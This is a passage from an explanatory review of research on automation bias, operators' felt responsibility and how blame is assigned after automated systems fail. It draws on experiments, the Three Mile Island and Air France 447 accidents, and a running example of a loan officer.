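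Students who noticed the first fault the automation missed had not been checking significantly more beforehand than those who overlooked it. This also supports Moray and Inagaki, because it suggests that whether someone catches a single failure is a poor guide to how well they have been monitoring. The sample was small, though, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

The training had no effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings they needed, and 74 per cent of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis. That diagnosis came immediately after the aid had missed a fault, which most students had noticed. The students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it.

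Bahner and colleagues compared this with a 2006 experiment from the same laboratory, in which the aid gave trainees wrong diagnoses instead of missing faults. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't look around more while the aid was silent. People seem to keep separate estimates of how often a machine fails at each of its jobs. In the rule, each function then has its own $q$, which changes only after bad experience with that function.

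The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely between experiments. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report 21 per cent for the laboratory's other 2008 experiment and 75 per cent for this one. They attribute most of these errors to people withdrawing attention from the evidence, and only a minority to weighing it badly.

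A larger experiment confirmed that people are less likely to follow an aid's wrong diagnosis if they have already seen it fail. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 students use a similar aid that carried out the repair itself once the student approved its diagnosis. The experimenters again told everyone to cross-check. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 20.4 per cent of the students who had never seen it fail followed the diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start.

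In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses in a row were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen five, and those in the longer sessions opened about as many readings at the end as at the start. The researchers had expected a long run of correct advice to make people steadily less careful, since each skipped check that does no harm encourages the next. Two hours may be too short for a habit of skipping checks to form, especially among paid students who had just heard that they must always check. An officer who has used the same model for two years might behave differently.

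### Looking but not seeing

About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in Bahner's experiment had opened every reading needed to reject it. That is only three or four people, but neither inattention to the gauges nor unwillingness to make the effort to check obviously explains their error.

They might have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway. Or they might have opened the readings out of habit without taking them in, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". Marta would be doing this if she opened the payslip and the bank statement in her usual order, closed both, and a moment later could not say what salary either showed.

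Reichenbach and colleagues tested for this by stopping the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and how those readings compared. Of the 11 students who had followed the aid, six had not opened everything they needed. Four had opened everything but seemed to have little or no awareness of what they had seen. The remaining student could apparently report the contradiction but had followed the aid anyway.

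These numbers are tiny, and a student who misread a graph might give the same answers as one who never took it in. But if the effect is real, click logs overstate how much people check. If a bank required Marta to open every document before approving a loan, its log would show that she had opened them all, but she might not check them any more than before.

Looking but not seeing also distinguishes the attention explanation from the payoff explanation. Someone who weighed effort against benefit would either check properly or not check at all. A person who opens the evidence and takes nothing in makes most of the effort of a check but gets almost none of the benefit, since $d$ has fallen close to zero. Attention can lapse like this without any calculation. The experimenters had also told the students to keep clicking, which gave them a reason to do so whether or not they expected to find anything.

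### Felt responsibility as part of the payoff

People who hold the first view can reply that the payoff rule already includes felt responsibility, as $s$. Suppose Marta feels 40 per cent of any loss as her own when the model advises her, and 20 per cent when it decides and she approves. If the error rate is 2 per cent in both cases, the value she places on a check falls from 6.4 to 3.2. That is below the unchanged cost of 4, so she stops checking solely because she feels less responsible.

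Responsibility may also direct attention. An officer who feels responsible for catching forged documents will probably look for them even when she is busy. Parasuraman and Manzey allow for this. Jovchevski and colleagues note that they list how an organisation distributes accountability as one influence on automation bias.

This reply makes the two views compatible but not equivalent. In the training experiments, people's checking changed when they learned about the machine's failures, even though their duties stayed the same. Supporters of the first view could answer that seeing the machine fail makes people feel needed, much as people loaf less when they expect a partner to do badly. But a general rise in felt responsibility should have improved checking of both alarms and diagnoses, and the training improved only one. Supporters could still suppose that people feel responsible for each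 function separately, but felt responsibility is then hard to distinguish from an estimate of the error rate.

The payoff view also implies that making people feel more responsible will have little effect on checking when the machine is almost never wrong. These experiments did not test this, because Bahner and Reichenbach's teams did not measure felt responsibility and their machines failed often enough for checking to be worthwhile. A proper test would have to vary both felt responsibility and the machine's reliability.

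### When low checking is a fault

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an operator who follows a machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence can be guilty of negligence when the stakes are high. Even if the operator intends no harm, someone in that role ought to have taken more care. They regard following the machine after attending to that evidence as a separate, stronger form of bias, in which the operator gives the machine's judgement more authority than it deserves. Looking but not seeing doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the operator has opened the evidence without attending to it.

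This conflicts less than it seems to with Moray and Inagaki, who would first ask whether the operator had checked less often than was optimal. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count evidence as accessible if bad design or too much work makes it unreasonably hard for the operator to reach. They also accept that relying on a system can be rational, particularly when it clearly outperforms people at something they can't verify in a reasonable time.

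A harder case is Marta, an officer who has time to check a model that is wrong 0.4 per cent of the time. Each check costs the bank 4 and saves it an expected 3.2, so skipping the check is sensible if only the bank's losses count. But if a wrong decision costs the applicant 1,000 as well as costing the bank 1,000, a check prevents an expected loss of 6.4 and is worth making. Marta would still skip it unless she felt more than 62.5 per cent of the combined loss as her own. Checking so little would then be reasonable towards her employer and arguably negligent towards the applicant. If the bank had set her targets on the assumption that she would skip such checks, much of the negligence would be the bank's.

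## The view that blame is loaded on the operator: moral crumple zones

According to the third view, Marta will probably get the blame for a missed error even when much of the fault is the bank's. This view is about how other people react to a bad outcome, so it could be true no matter why the operator missed the error.

### What the crumple zone protects

The front of a car crumples in a crash to absorb force that would otherwise reach the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the operator can similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility. A moral crumple zone, however, protects the technological system by shifting blame to the nearest human. The machine keeps its reputation for working properly, and attention moves away from the designers, managers and regulators who shaped what it did.

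Elish describes a moral crumple zone as more than scapegoating, because it can form without anyone intending it, through the way a system was set up beforehand. In American aviation, her example, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover the aircraft, the autopilot has still met its standard, and only the pilot counts as having malfunctioned.

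Elish credits automation with making flying much safer, and she doesn't think operators always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician quickly typed a particular wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't, so the technician gave another. The *New York Times* blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no sign of trouble except patients' reports of pain. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

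### Three Mile Island

Elish's two main cases involve older automation. The first is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The fullest early account of the accident is the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979).

At about 4 a.m. some water pumps stopped, and the automation shut down the reactor within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to let off pressure, but then stuck open. Cooling water drained out through it for two hours and 22 minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically and could have replaced the water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was uncovered and severely damaged.

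The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light on the panel, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The utility had installed the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, as the Kemeny Commission also found. The water level in one tank was rising, and the operators had been trained to worry about overfilling the system. No instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind.

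The press focused on the operators. Elish quotes a *Los Angeles Times* headline from 11 April, "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *NRC's Operator Licensing Program* (1979) that by mid-May the chairman of the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission had publicly named human error as a major factor. That August, Time ran an article titled *Human error is to blame*.

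The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but it did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It blamed poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to pass on warnings, and concluded that such an accident was "eventually inevitable". Most of the eight investigations covered by GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) also found a combination of causes.

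Elish thinks that even the Kemeny Commission contrasted failing humans with working technology, and quotes its remark that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. This reading is a little unfair, because the commission's next sentence also attributes problems to the plant's management and the regulator. A better example for Elish is the separate statement in which Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, called the accident a demonstration that the equipment was effective. But Pigford held the utility primarily responsible, along with its suppliers, rather than the people in the control room.

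### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode that no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

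Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the two co-pilots raised it. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It stopped when the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computers rejected the readings as invalid, and started again when he lowered the nose, so the right action set off the alarm. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing, and Elish describes one pushing forward while the other pulled back. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

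France's air accident investigators, the BEA, published their final report in July 2012. In the synopsis, they attributed the accident to six events. The first was the loss of consistent airspeeds, and the other five were things the crew did or failed to do. They also made 41 safety recommendations, covering areas such as training, cockpit design and certification. CNN's headline was that the pilots had "failed to react swiftly". Elish complains that CNN's readers learned only in the second half of the story that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. The complaint is fair, but the story's emphasis on the pilots closely matched the BEA's synopsis.

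A Paris appeal court has since moved much of the blame from the pilots to Airbus and Air France. In 2023 a French court had acquitted both companies, finding "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash, as Claims Journal reported in *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted them of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. According to its summary, *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court found that Airbus had underrated the danger of sensor failures and been slow to warn airlines, and that Air France had trained its crews inadequately. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' faults alone caused the crash. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

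The verdict suggests that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, though in this case the correction took 17 years. It doesn't measure the pilots' share of the fault, because they had died and were not on trial.

### Four questions for any accident

Elish doesn't give a procedure for deciding whether an operator was a moral crumple zone, but her argument suggests four questions:

1. **Control:** could the operator have done something that would have prevented the harm?
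2. **Information:** did the displays, training and procedures make it clear that this action was needed?
3. **Time:** did the operator have long enough to work this out and act?
4. **Blame:** how much of the fault did other people assign to the operator?

An operator needs control, information and time, so heavy blame is unfair if any one of them is seriously lacking. Suppose Marta can veto any of 100 letters, which reach her at four o'clock and go out at five. She has control and all the documents, but only 36 seconds for each file. If the bank blames her for the bad loans that get through, she is a moral crumple zone. If she had only ten letters, with six minutes for each, and opened none of the files, she would largely deserve the blame.

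The operators at Three Mile Island had a great deal of physical control, since leaving the emergency pumps alone would have prevented the damage. Their responsibility is 1 on the $1/(N+1)$ measure that Douer and Meyer cite, because no other change was necessary. But anyone else whose action alone would have prevented the damage also scores 1, so the measure can't show that the operators deserved most of the blame.

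The operators' information was poor, though not as poor as Elish suggests. She writes that the control room had no indicator for a separate pair of valves, which maintenance workers had wrongly left closed. According to the Kemeny Commission, the room had two lights for those valves. A maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The operators also failed to heed other signs that the relief valve was open. But the managers and engineers who came to help were also slow to understand the problem, so individual carelessness is a less likely explanation.

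The answer on time is less clear. In September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the same kind of valve stuck open as at Three Mile Island, and operators made the same mistake with the emergency pumps. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the incident had no serious consequences. The crew at Three Mile Island had much longer before anyone stopped the leak. But Davis-Besse was running at only 9 per cent power, compared with 97 per cent at Three Mile Island. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. The Kemeny Commission found that nobody passed the correct instructions to other plants.

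Any estimate of the operators' share of the blame is rough, because headlines don't quantify it. The coverage in the spring and summer of 1979 fits Elish's pattern, since it put most of the fault on operators who had seriously misleading information. The presidential inquiry's report that October fits the pattern much less well.

### The opposite worry: nobody to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worries that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. People can control an ordinary machine in this sense because its manual describes what it will do. The operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

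Machines that learn while in use break this arrangement, because their behaviour depends partly on what they learn after leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from video which kinds of ground are easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not tell it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned on Mars. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so its designer has to allow some mistakes. Matthias concludes that blaming either person would be unjust, and that society needs new moral and legal rules for these cases.

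One reply to Matthias is that somebody still chose to use an unpredictable machine. He partly accepts this, writing that a company that sells learning lifts without warning buyers of the dangers might be responsible for selling them, though not for a particular lift's behaviour. His argument is also weaker for an AI model that stops learning before release, because its developer can at least test the version people will use. It still partly applies, since nobody can test every input or easily tell what a neural network has learned.

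Matthias is writing about who can fairly be blamed, and Elish about who actually gets blamed, so both can be right. Suppose Marta's bank uses a model that keeps learning, and it starts refusing nurses who work night shifts for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Perhaps no individual is at fault, but customers shout at Marta because she answers the phone. In this case a responsibility gap leads to a moral crumple zone. If a learning lift strands a passenger and there is no operator to blame, there may be a gap without a crumple zone. There was probably no gap at Three Mile Island or on Flight 447, because the machines didn't learn and investigators or courts could name the organisations whose decisions contributed.

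### What two famous accidents can't show

Elish chose accidents that ended badly and became famous, so her cases can't show how common the pattern is. To measure that, researchers would need a list of failures compiled without regard to who was blamed, including those in which the operator prevented an accident. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris, Air France crews had repeatedly encountered iced sensors in 2008 and 2009. A study of the Flight 447 crash alone would miss those incidents, which could count against the pilots, because other crews coped, or against the airline, because it had ample warning.

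The choice of headlines raises a similar problem. Physics Today reported that the Kemeny Commission did not put all the blame on the operators, so at least some of the press gave a fuller account. A handful of quotations can't show whether Elish is right about the coverage, though a systematic count of articles might still support her.

Operators can also neglect a duty they could have met. Elish accepts that the Flight 447 pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and argues that automation had left them badly prepared. That is a good reason to blame the airline and the manufacturer as well, but it doesn't obviously clear the pilots. It is even harder to argue that the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash, who according to police was streaming a television programme, merely took the blame for the system's failures. Yet experiments on monitoring suggest that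 many people's attention would lapse in such a job, so a company that relies on constant vigilance shares the fault even when the operator is negligent.

### Where the three views disagree

The diffusion view, the attention and payoff view, and the crumple-zone view differ on four points:

1. **Whether the AI's role changes felt responsibility.** Only the diffusion view depends on operators feeling less responsible as the AI moves from advising to deciding. If operators expect to take the blame for whatever the machine does, they might even feel more responsible.

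2. **Whether the role changes checking, and why.** The diffusion view predicts less checking when the AI decides. If attention and payoff are what matter, the role should make a difference only when it changes the workload, the cost of a check or the chance of finding and stopping an error.

3. **Whether accountability restores checking.** It should on the diffusion view, provided that others can see each operator's own work. On the payoff view it should help only while errors are common or costly enough to be worth looking for. The crumple-zone view adds a warning that making operators answerable may simply settle in advance who takes the blame, without giving them any more control, information or time.

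4. **Where blame lands.** An operator who relaxes in the expectation of sharing the blame, like Darley and Latané's bystanders, is making a mistake if Elish is right, because outsiders will blame the operator and not the machine. If people instead assign blame according to control, the operator's share should fall as the AI takes over the decision.

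## Whether the AI's role changes how responsible people feel

If sharing a decision with a machine weakens responsibility, operators should feel less responsible as the AI moves from advising to deciding. Few researchers have tested this by giving people the same task with the AI in each role. The closest experiment narrows the operator's choices until they can only approve what the AI has picked.

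### Narrowing the choice from six actions to one

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) recruited 280 people online and analysed the answers of 274. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone that was flying itself. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

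An AI assistant greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the other groups from four, two or one. The experimenters simulated the assistant and made it perfect, so it left the correct action available in each of the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so every participant had at least one crash to judge. Participants then rated statements from 1 to 7, including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

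People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six options, and those three groups did not differ detectably from each other. People with one option also decided faster and more accurately, while the other three groups were about equally fast and accurate.

Dividing each published test statistic by 273, one less than the number of participants, gives a rough idea of how much the number of options mattered:

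| What Faas and colleagues measured | Variation in ranks that the number of options accounts for |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the first nine situations | 47% |
| Own responsibility for the crash | 36% |
| Belief in having caused the crash or been able to prevent it | 21% |
| Time taken to decide | 11% |
| Having foreseen or understood the crash | 7% |
| The AI's responsibility for the crash | 4% |

The effect on felt responsibility is large for a questionnaire measure. It's less clear whether participants shifted the responsibility they no longer felt onto the AI. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility stayed the same, but the results include a significant difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

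Faas and colleagues suggest that participants treated the AI as a moral agent because they held it about as responsible as its developer. But participants only rated whether "the system was responsible for the crash", and people also call a faulty brake responsible for a crash without thinking it has duties.

### Having a choice, or having made mistakes

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing felt responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. If so, an approver or someone with a veto might feel about as responsible as someone the AI only advises. Marta's position under approval or veto is closer to having two options than one, because her refusal would stop a bad loan, while participants with one option could refuse it but could not save the drone by doing so.

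Mistakes, rather than having a choice, might explain the threshold. In the first nine situations, the group with one option could hardly go wrong except by rejecting the action or running out of time. The other groups made more errors, so they probably saw more crashes, some of them their own fault, and may have thought of those when the questionnaire mentioned "the crash of the drone". Accuracy and felt responsibility followed the same pattern across the four groups, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of having made mistakes. A version with easier situations, in which people with two options rarely erred, would help separate them.

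Nobody could have prevented the final crash, so the groups did not differ in their actual control over it. If participants were thinking of that crash when they answered, having options made them feel responsible for something they could not change.

The participants were lay people watching a simulation, so no real person or parcel was at risk. Professional overseers know that a crash could end their careers, which might keep them feeling responsible even when they have only one button to press. The experimenters also asked participants three questions about the reasons for each decision, which may have made those with a choice feel more responsible than they would on an ordinary shift.

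The assistant's perfect accuracy also matters, because no participant lost the correct action to an AI error. An overseer who discovered that the AI had greyed out the only safe action might feel angry at the system or guilty for not having noticed sooner, but the experiment can't show which.

Faas and colleagues worry that designers will exploit the threshold by adding pseudo-choices, on-screen options that can't improve the outcome. They count the "reject all" button as one, and people may have rarely used it because it couldn't improve the outcome. The group with one option rejected it 22 times in about 700 decisions, and the other three groups made 28 rejections between them. (The paper's discussion gives the total as 44 instead of 50.) Faas and colleagues argue that it would also be unreasonable to hold overseers responsible if an AI left them one suitable and one unsuitable action.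 People might still feel responsible in that case, which is a good reason not to treat the feeling as proof of real control.

Restricting the options improved performance only when it removed the choice altogether. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that, for an organisation that cares mainly about accuracy, this is an argument against having an overseer at all.

### How much of the decision was left to the person

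Felt responsibility fell in a single step in the drone experiment. Causal responsibility would normally fall more gradually. Douer and Meyer give a version of their formula that is easy to apply to a table of counts:

$$\text{Resp} = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the person's choice $X$ and the machine's output $Y$ taken together, so subtracting $H(Y)$ leaves the unpredictability that the person adds. (Two of their later papers misprint the $H(Y)$ as $H(X)$.)

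Suppose Marta can veto loans the model grants but can't reverse its refusals. The model grants 50 loans and refuses 50, and she vetoes 5 of those it granted. There are then three kinds of file: 45 that the model granted and she let through, 5 that she vetoed, and 50 that the model refused.

- The model's outputs are evenly split, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit.
- The three kinds of file together give $H(X,Y) = 0.45\log_2\frac{1}{0.45} + 0.05\log_2\frac{1}{0.05} + 0.5\log_2\frac{1}{0.5} = 1.234$ bits.
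- The final decisions are 45 grants and 55 refusals, so $H(X)$ is 0.993 bits.

Her share of causal responsibility is (1.234 − 1) / 0.993, or about 24 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when she could correct five errors in each direction. The one-way veto roughly halved her share, even though she caught every bad loan the model granted.

A similar calculation works for the drone, assuming that people choose each of the six actions equally often overall and choose evenly among the options the AI leaves them. The person's share of causal responsibility is then $\log_2 k / \log_2 6$, where $k$ is the number of options left. This gives 100 per cent for six options, 77 for four, 39 for two and 0 for one. If felt responsibility followed causal responsibility, people with two options should have felt much less responsible than people with six, but Faas and colleagues found no detectable difference.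 People may care more about having a choice than about how many options they have.

This is only an illustration, because someone who understood the situations would not choose evenly. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small, steady decline. The formula assumes that the person and the machine behave the same way throughout, so it gives a single average even for an officer who reads every file in the morning and none after lunch.

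### How people rate their own contribution

In Douer and Meyer's experiments testing the formula, people's sense of their own contribution followed their causal responsibility more closely. In the first, the 2019 inspection task, the indicator's role was always to advise, while its accuracy and the student's varied.

| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Measured share | Rating of own contribution (1–7) | "A human remains responsible" (1–7) |
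|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Low | High | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| High | Low | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| High | High | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Students' ratings of their own contribution ranked the four situations in the same order as their measured contributions did. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge their contribution quite accurately. However, they rescaled both sets of numbers before comparing them, so the results show that people can rank situations by how much they contribute, but not that they know the amount.

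The second row suggests that people can overestimate how much of a decision they have handed over. These students kept nearly half of the decision, yet their average rating of 2.5 means they saw themselves as relying mainly on the system. This is only suggestive, because a seven-point scale doesn't translate neatly into percentages.

Douer and Meyer also found that students' opinion of the system's ability explained more of their felt responsibility than their measured contribution did. If this is right, Marta could feel less responsible because a colleague praised the model, even if she overruled it as often as before. But the students rated the system's ability and their own responsibility at the same time, after using the system, so we can't tell from the analysis which belief came first.

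The last column covers a different kind of responsibility. Douer and Meyer use its statement, that a human "remains responsible", to measure how students judged another person in the same position, but the wording also suggests duty. Students who rated their own contribution at 2.5 still gave this statement 4.3. People may accept that the machine did most of the work and still think a person should answer for it. However, the two questions differ in several ways, so the gap could be due to wording.

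A second experiment gave 30 students a system that was good at telling defective items from intact ones but was set to put more weight than they did on avoiding missed defects. It showed red for about 80 per cent of items, and only about half of those were defective. Students' measured share was 85 per cent with this system, compared with 43 per cent with an equally discerning one set to match their priorities. Their rating of their own contribution was also higher, at 4.2 compared with 2.3.

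Felt responsibility therefore changed by nearly two points on a seven-point scale while the machine's role stayed the same. This complicates any comparison between roles outside the laboratory, because a bank will probably let a model decide only once the model is very good. If Marta feels less responsible afterwards, the cause could be her new role, the better model or both.

### The person at the controls and the person watching

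In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) repeated the inspection task with 30 pairs of engineering students. In each pair, one student, the actor, made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched. The actors were poor at the task, and each pair used two systems, one about as poor as the actors and one much better.

Actors rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with the poor system and 2.5 with the good one. Observers rated the actors at 4.2 and 3.1. The observers noticed that the better system left the actor less to do, but their ratings dropped only about half as much as the actors' own. When the experimenters asked which system the actors had relied on more, the observers again reported a smaller difference than the actors did.

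The actors rated their own ability above the poor system's, although the two were equally good. Douer and Meyer think the actors treated the system's errors as typical of it and were more forgiving of their own.

Marta's manager, watching her approve the output of an excellent model, might therefore think she has more influence over the decisions than she feels she has. The manager may be right, since the actors' measured share with the good system was 49 per cent and their own ratings may have been too low. However, the observers in this experiment were fellow students with nothing at stake, and a manager who has to explain a bad loan may judge less generously.

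### A robot as subordinate, peer or supervisor

An organisation can also change a machine's apparent role by giving it a different title. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, had people sort and assemble objects with a partner. The partner was a person, a human-like robot or a machine-like robot, and the experimenters described it as a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. A man operated the robot remotely and spoke for it, using the same script in every condition.

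The researchers expected people to feel less responsible when working with a robot supervisor, because people generally defer to those with higher status. They also expected people to give more of the responsibility to a human-like robot than to a machine-like one. People do not think a tool such as a hammer can share responsibility, and a machine-like subordinate would seem most like a tool.

Participants kept more responsibility for the task when they worked with the machine-like robot, especially when it was their subordinate. This gives some support to the idea that rank matters, but the difference between the two kinds of robot was clearer. Giving a robot the title of supervisor also changes less than really changing its role, because the supervisor robot still could not carry out its choices without the participant.

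The experiment is valuable in large part because it distinguishes reliance from responsibility. Hinds and colleagues point out that a writer can rely on a spell checker and still feel responsible for choosing the right word. Similarly, an operator who accepts most of an AI's advice may still feel responsible for the result.

According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kim and Hinds later found that people gave a robot more blame or credit when it behaved autonomously, even if that behaviour had not directly affected the task. People may therefore feel less responsible when a machine appears to act on its own, whether or not it has taken over any of the task.

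### When ratings and timing disagree

All the results so far rely on asking people how they feel. Psychologists who study the sense of agency, the feeling of causing events, have looked for a less direct measure. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Sense of Agency* points out that "Did you do that?" is an odd question when nobody else could have done it.

The most common alternative to asking people directly is to measure temporal binding, the tendency to judge the time between a voluntary action and its effect as shorter than it was. Many researchers treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

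Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, used both measures. Participants watched a circle grow on a screen and pressed a key to stop it. They lost points every time, but they lost most if nobody stopped the circle before it turned red. Sometimes they played alone, and sometimes with an artificial partner called Bobby, a smiling face that could also stop the circle. Bobby was a simple program with preset behaviour.

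After each round, participants estimated the length of a short interval between a tone and a change of colour by holding down the space bar for the same amount of time. They then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. With Bobby, they reported less control than when they played alone, but they judged the interval to be shorter. Researchers usually interpret a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency, so the two measures gave opposite results.

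In a second experiment, the researchers added a condition in which Bobby could watch but not act. Both measures in that condition matched those for playing alone, so the effect depended on Bobby's ability to act, according to Dolan's (2026) press report, *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*. The report gives 123 and 102 participants for the two experiments. The difference between the two versions of Bobby is close to the difference between an AI that can carry out a decision and one that can't, although Bobby never gave advice.

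Le and colleagues measured only time estimates and ratings of control, although Dolan writes that people felt less responsible while their unconscious brain activity showed more tracking of their own actions. Feeling less in control is not the same as feeling less responsible. The feeling may also have been accurate, since participants had less say over when the circle stopped if Bobby could stop it at any moment.

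Le and colleagues suggest that the ratings reflect how people consciously assign responsibility, while the timing reflects how strongly the mind links an action to its effect. When someone else could act, the mind might need a stronger link to keep track of who did what. This is plausible, but earlier results don't fit it well. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a 2014 review, describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people working with a computer partner showed no temporal binding, even when they knew that they had caused the tone themselves.

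Researchers also disagree about what temporal binding measures. Le and colleagues acknowledge evidence that it occurs when one event causes another without anyone intending it. Woolford and Suzuki (2026) conclude that it mainly reflects how predictable an effect is. Until researchers settle this, the timing result is weak evidence that operators feel more responsible than they report.

The fall in reported control is better supported. Le and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Beyer and colleagues found the same fall with human partners. Ciardo and colleagues found it with a physical robot but not with a mechanical pump. A machine's presence may affect people only if they see it as having intentions. That would fit the result from Hinds and colleagues, and it might mean that a conversational AI affects felt responsibility more than an alarm light does.

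### Do people delegate to be rid of responsibility?

In the experiments above, the researchers fixed the machine's role. When people can choose whether to hand over a decision, some may do so to avoid being responsible for it. Economists have found that people do this with human delegates. In a 2012 study by Bartling and Fischbacher, delegating an unfair decision to someone else shifted responsibility and reduced punishment by third parties.

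Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, tested whether the same applies to AI in two experiments with a total of 5,639 people. Participants chose between two donations in their name, either $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The experimenters paid out one donation in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant. If they delegated, they would never learn which charity received the money.

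In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17 per cent delegated the decision when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 per cent when it was a person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8 per cent delegated when it was an AI and 18.3 per cent when it was a person. Most people decided for themselves, but delegation was more common with an AI, even though other studies generally find that people don't want machines to make moral decisions.

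Participants in the first experiment explained their choice in their own words. Converting the published percentages into numbers of people gives the following:

| | AI as delegate | Person as delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated, out of about 400 | 68 | 27 |
| Said that the delegate would decide better | 30 | 1 |
| Said that they wanted to hand over responsibility | 13 | 12 |

Almost exactly the same number of people wanted to hand responsibility to the AI as to the person. The AI was more popular mainly because people thought it would make a better decision. Taken at face value, these results mean that responsibility explains little of the AI's greater popularity.

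Hüholt and Szech suspect that belief in the AI's ability is partly an excuse. The experimenters had told participants nothing about how the AI worked, so participants could believe whatever made delegating seem reasonable. The second experiment tested this by making the decision hypothetical for half of the participants. They answered the same question about delegating, but no donation followed. If people talk themselves into trusting an AI so that they can escape responsibility, they should rate its ability more highly when the decision is real.

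People who could delegate to an AI rated it slightly higher for moral decisions when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical, with averages of 2.81 and 2.63 out of 5. People who could delegate only to a person gave the AI an average of 2.47 in both cases. All of these averages were below the middle of the scale. Hüholt and Szech assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference probably comes from the stakes. The higher rating may not be an excuse for delegating, since people may think harder about what an AI can do when a real donation depends on it.

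People also delegated to the AI more often when decisions were real (29.7 per cent) than when they were hypothetical (25.9 per cent), but delegation to a person fell from 20.7 per cent in hypothetical decisions to 15.9 per cent in real ones. A wish to escape a real burden would explain the rise but not the fall, because another person could have taken on the same burden. Hüholt and Szech had not predicted the fall.

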